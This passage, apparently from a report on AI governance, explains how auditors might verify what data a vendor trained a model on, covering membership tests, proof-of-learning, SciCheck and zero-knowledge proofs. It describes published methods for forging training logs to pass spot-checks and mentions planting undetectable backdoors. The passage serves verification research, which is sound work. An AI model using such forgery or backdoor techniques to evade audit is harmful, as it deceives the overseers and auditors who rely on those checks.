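Models usually give more confident answers about examples they trained on, so an auditor can use a membership test to judge whether a given example was in the training data. Many of these tests rely on shadow models, which imitate the target model. The auditor trains them on known data to see how a model responds to examples it trained on. To build shadow models, the auditor needs to know how the vendor trained its model.

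*Data Provenance via Differential Auditing* (Mu, Pang and Zhu, 2022) proposes a test that doesn't use shadow models. The auditor gives the model an example, alters the example slightly, and measures how much the answer changes. The change should be larger for training data, because the alteration turns an example the model was trained on into one it wasn't. In a first experiment with two image classifiers and two sets of pictures, Mu and colleagues added random noise, and the change was larger for training data in most categories. They then designed alterations to increase the difference between training data and other data.

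They also argue that an auditor should usually test a group of examples instead of one. Suppose the alteration changes the model's confidence by an average of 12 percentage points for training records and 10 for others, with a standard deviation of 15 within each group. A single record would reveal almost nothing. With 1,000 records of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.67 points, so a 2-point gap would be three times as large and unlikely to be chance.

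That calculation is valid only if the two groups differ solely in whether the vendor trained on them. If the comparison records came from another hospital or a later year, the model might fit them less well for that reason alone. The hospital network could avoid this problem by withholding the records of 1,000 randomly chosen patients before the handover. Few data owners plan that far ahead, and without such a group an auditor can't reliably estimate the test's error rate. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier research that membership tests can't reliably confirm or refute that a specific record was used, particularly for large models.

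### Why absence is harder to show

Showing that the vendor did *not* use certain data is harder than showing that it did. One clear trace can be enough to show use, but a trace may be missing even if the vendor used the data. The model may have learned little from the record, later training may have overwritten what it learned, or the test may be too weak.

Suppose a patient objects to the use of their record, and the vendor replies with what it says is a log of every batch of training data, which doesn't include the record. An auditor could rerun the logged steps to see whether they lead to the vendor's weights, but *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains why a match would not prove that the record was left out of training. Each training step depends on the average effect of a batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. If three records would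 push a certain weight by 2, 4 and 9, their average effect is 5, the same as for three other records that would push it by 3, 5 and 7. A vendor who trained on the patient's record could therefore search for substitute records that produce almost the same steps, and log those instead.

The same difficulty affects unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove the influence of certain data from a finished model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several sets of weights can be close enough to the expected result to pass a check. A log that seems to show training without a patient's data may therefore also fit a model that learned from that data.

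### Proof-of-learning

The idea of checking a training log by rerunning parts of it comes from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted to help a developer prove ownership of a stolen model, and to help a company check work that it had paid others to do. An auditor of the hospital example's vendor would use the method like this:

1. During training, the vendor saves the weights at regular intervals, say every 100 steps. These saved copies are called checkpoints. It also logs which records it used at each step, hashes of the data, and the settings.
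2. The auditor picks some of the intervals.
3. For each one, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start, repeats the 100 steps on the same records, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the vendor's next checkpoint.
4. The interval passes if the distance is below a threshold, δ.

The threshold can't be zero, because even an honest rerun gives slightly different weights. It has to satisfy:

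```
error in an honest rerun  <  δ  <<  distance between two separate training runs
```

Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, so Jia and colleagues suggested checking only some intervals, such as those with the largest changes in each pass through the data. They expected a forger's log to contain suspiciously large jumps. They also showed that a thief who has only the final weights would need at least as much work to reverse the training steps back to the start as to train the model.

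### How to forge a training log

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes the earliest published attack, which exploits the threshold δ and doesn't require the forger to reverse the training. For example, if the final weights are a distance of 10 from an invented starting point and δ is 0.1, the forger can draw a straight line between the two points and place 200 false checkpoints along it, 0.05 apart. The forger then makes up training data that barely change the weights. When the auditor reruns an interval, the weights hardly move and end about 0.05 from the next checkpoint. This is within δ, so the interval passes.

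In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues found that this attack depended on settings that favoured the forger. Its inventors had let the forger choose the interval between checkpoints and had allowed the weights to be 10 per cent off after 100 steps. When Fang and colleagues made the interval and threshold ten times smaller, the attack no longer worked. But they then devised attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. They also showed that a forger who knows how the auditor selects intervals can influence which ones are checked. If the auditor always checks the intervals with the largest weight changes, for example, the forger could make sure that those intervals are genuine.

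Fang's group, which included several of the inventors of proof-of-learning, concluded that nobody can currently prove such a scheme secure. To set the best threshold, researchers would need a better account of how small errors spread during training. To rule out forgeries that take little computation, they would also need to know whether someone with the final weights can find another valid path to them, which is an open mathematical problem. The group suggests requiring developers to commit to their data in advance, for example by publishing a hash. In the hospital example, this would stop the vendor from inventing data later.

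According to Akgül and colleagues, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) investigates whether a verifier can efficiently check that certain records were in the training data, even when the developer can't share the whole dataset. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed making proof-of-learning efficient enough for very large models and making it resistant to forgers as unsolved problems.

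### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors divide long sums among many small processors, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary from run to run. The differences are tiny, but they can grow because each training step builds on the one before.

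Other differences come from choices that software makes at random, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A developer can record and repeat these choices. Akgül and colleagues also switched on deterministic settings in their graphics software and fixed the versions of their tools, but they still expected some variation. Aguirre and Millet argue that an auditor therefore can't validate a model's bill of materials by retraining the model, even with the same code and data. They add that retraining would often be too expensive anyway.

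### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines partial reruns with the logs described in the previous section. A scientist can experiment freely but must publish a complete plan before any training run that they want verified. During the run, the scientist saves checkpoints and, after each pass through the data, publishes the root of a Merkle tree that covers them. A second scientist then checks the run.

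One check is statistical. The second scientist trains a reference model under the same plan and compares statistics from each training step, such as the size and direction of the changes to the weights. The other is a spot-check. The second scientist reruns ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each and calculates:

```
              distance from the rerun's end to the logged end
error = -----------------------------------------------------------
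        distance from the segment's start to the rerun's end
```

A perfect match gives 0. If the scientist skipped the segment and logged the same weights at both ends, the error is 1.

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three kinds of small neural network. Some of the dishonest runs used corrupted training data or reversed part of each weight change, and SciCheck rejected all of these. In others, the scientist skipped part of the training and filled the gap with statistics copied from earlier steps. The statistical detectors were little better than a coin toss at recognising these runs, so catching them depended on the spot-check. If the scientist skipped a share s of the segments and the checker draws k at random, the chance of missing all the skipped ones is at most (1 − s)^k:

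| Share of training skipped | Predicted chance of passing, with 10 segments | Share that passed the full check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31 to 47% |
| 30% | 3% | 2 to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

To catch 95 per cent of runs that skip a tenth of the training, the checker would need 29 segments.

Nondeterminism caused errors even at this small scale. For one type of network, the threshold for acceptable error ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on how well the second scientist could reproduce their own training. SciCheck wrongly rejected 4.4 per cent of the honest runs of that type, but no honest runs of other types. With one of the looser thresholds, it also accepted a segment in which the scientist had done only 35 of the 50 steps.

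The spot-check took less than 1.5 seconds per run, but the whole procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. Since nearly all of the procedure's benefit came from the spot-check, most of the reference run might be unnecessary, although the checker would still need some honest segments to set the threshold.

SciCheck is still far from able to audit a language model. The largest network tested had about 500,000 parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgers who design their logs to survive a rerun, as Fang's group did. They note that a scientist who tampers with only one segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor, would have been caught 1.5 to 12 per cent of the time. The design doesn't yet check that the segments join up and end at the released model, so a scientist could log one run and deliver the result of another.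 Comparing hashes would easily close that gap.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The vendor could use one to prove to the auditor that it followed the agreed training procedure without disclosing any patient records.

Software first turns every calculation in the training run into equations between whole numbers. The vendor knows numbers that satisfy all the equations, but those numbers include the patients' data. Many proof systems therefore encode the numbers as polynomials and check the equations at randomly chosen points. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points, so if the system picks a point at random from about 2^255 possibilities, a false claim will almost certainly fail. The auditor doesn't rerun the training, so differences between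 graphics processors don't matter.

Akgül and colleagues apply this to fine-tuning with LoRA add-ons. Before training, the vendor would publish the hash of the base model, a description of the procedure and the root of a Merkle tree built from the patient records. The finished proof shows that applying that procedure to that base model, with records from that tree, would produce the delivered weights, within stated rounding limits. It can also show that the vendor kept to quotas, such as a maximum share of medical examples, without revealing which examples the vendor used. When the researchers deliberately changed the learning rate during a run, the proof failed.

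The auditor only has to check the final proof, which was about 4 megabytes and took about 0.18 seconds to check on a laptop. Producing the proof is much slower. On a server with several high-end graphics processors, each training step took 16.8 seconds to prove with a small add-on and 31.2 seconds with one twice the size. At the paper's batch size of 64, one pass through the 92,000 records would take 1,438 steps, so proving them would take roughly 7 to 12 hours, not counting the time to combine the proofs. The approximations also made the models slightly worse at predicting text, raising a standard measure of error by 2 to 3 per cent.

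A hospital vendor could probably manage that, but the paper doesn't name the base model or give its number of parameters, so it is hard to predict how much computation a particular model would need. Akgül and colleagues say that proving training that adjusts all of a model's weights still takes a lot of computation. Trusted hardware can provide similar evidence with much less computation, but the auditor must then trust the chip and whoever has physical access to it.

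The proof also doesn't check whether the data is accurate. Each entry in the Merkle tree can include a record's source and licence, but someone has to enter those by hand. If the vendor labels an invented patient as a real one, the proof will correctly show that the vendor trained the model on the record with that label. The proof doesn't cover the history of the base model either. Unless someone else supplies the random numbers, a dishonest vendor might be able to choose them to plant one of the backdoors that no efficient test can find.

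### Which false records these methods would expose

The methods work best against a vendor who lies about its own training, and don't help much with anything that happened before the data reached the vendor:

| False statement in the record | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| The vendor names the wrong base model | A comparison of weights, or of answers if the weights are unavailable |
| The vendor denies using another hospital's records | A membership test on a large group of those records, if the auditor has a fair comparison group |
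| The vendor says it trained only on the 92,000 records, but added 20,000 synthetic notes | Partial reruns or a zero-knowledge proof, if the vendor had to commit to the data first |
| The vendor logs a full training run but skipped half of it | Partial reruns or a zero-knowledge proof |
| The vendor says it trained 3 candidate models, but trained 40 | None of these methods |
| The contractor says the 8,000 deleted records were duplicates | None of these methods |
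| The hospital network includes invented patients and describes them as real | None of these methods |

The synthetic notes would make up about 18 per cent of the combined data, and whether a check detects them depends on when the vendor used them. If the vendor mixed them in throughout training, nearly every batch of 64 would contain some, so almost any rerun on the declared records should fail. If the vendor saved them for the end and logged false segments in their place, a check of ten random segments would miss them about 14 per cent of the time, and a check of 29 about 0.3 per cent. A forger who knew how to exploit the threshold might escape detection more often.

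The model the vendor delivered contains no trace of the 37 candidates missing from the record. SciCheck would keep a list of every plan the vendor submitted for verification, but it deliberately does not record earlier experiments.

Even a perfect proof of training would not expose the contractor's false entry, because the proof starts from the 92,000 records that remained. An auditor would have to obtain the deleted rows and look for their supposed duplicates in the delivered file. To detect the invented patients, the auditor would have to ask the clinics for evidence that they had treated those people.
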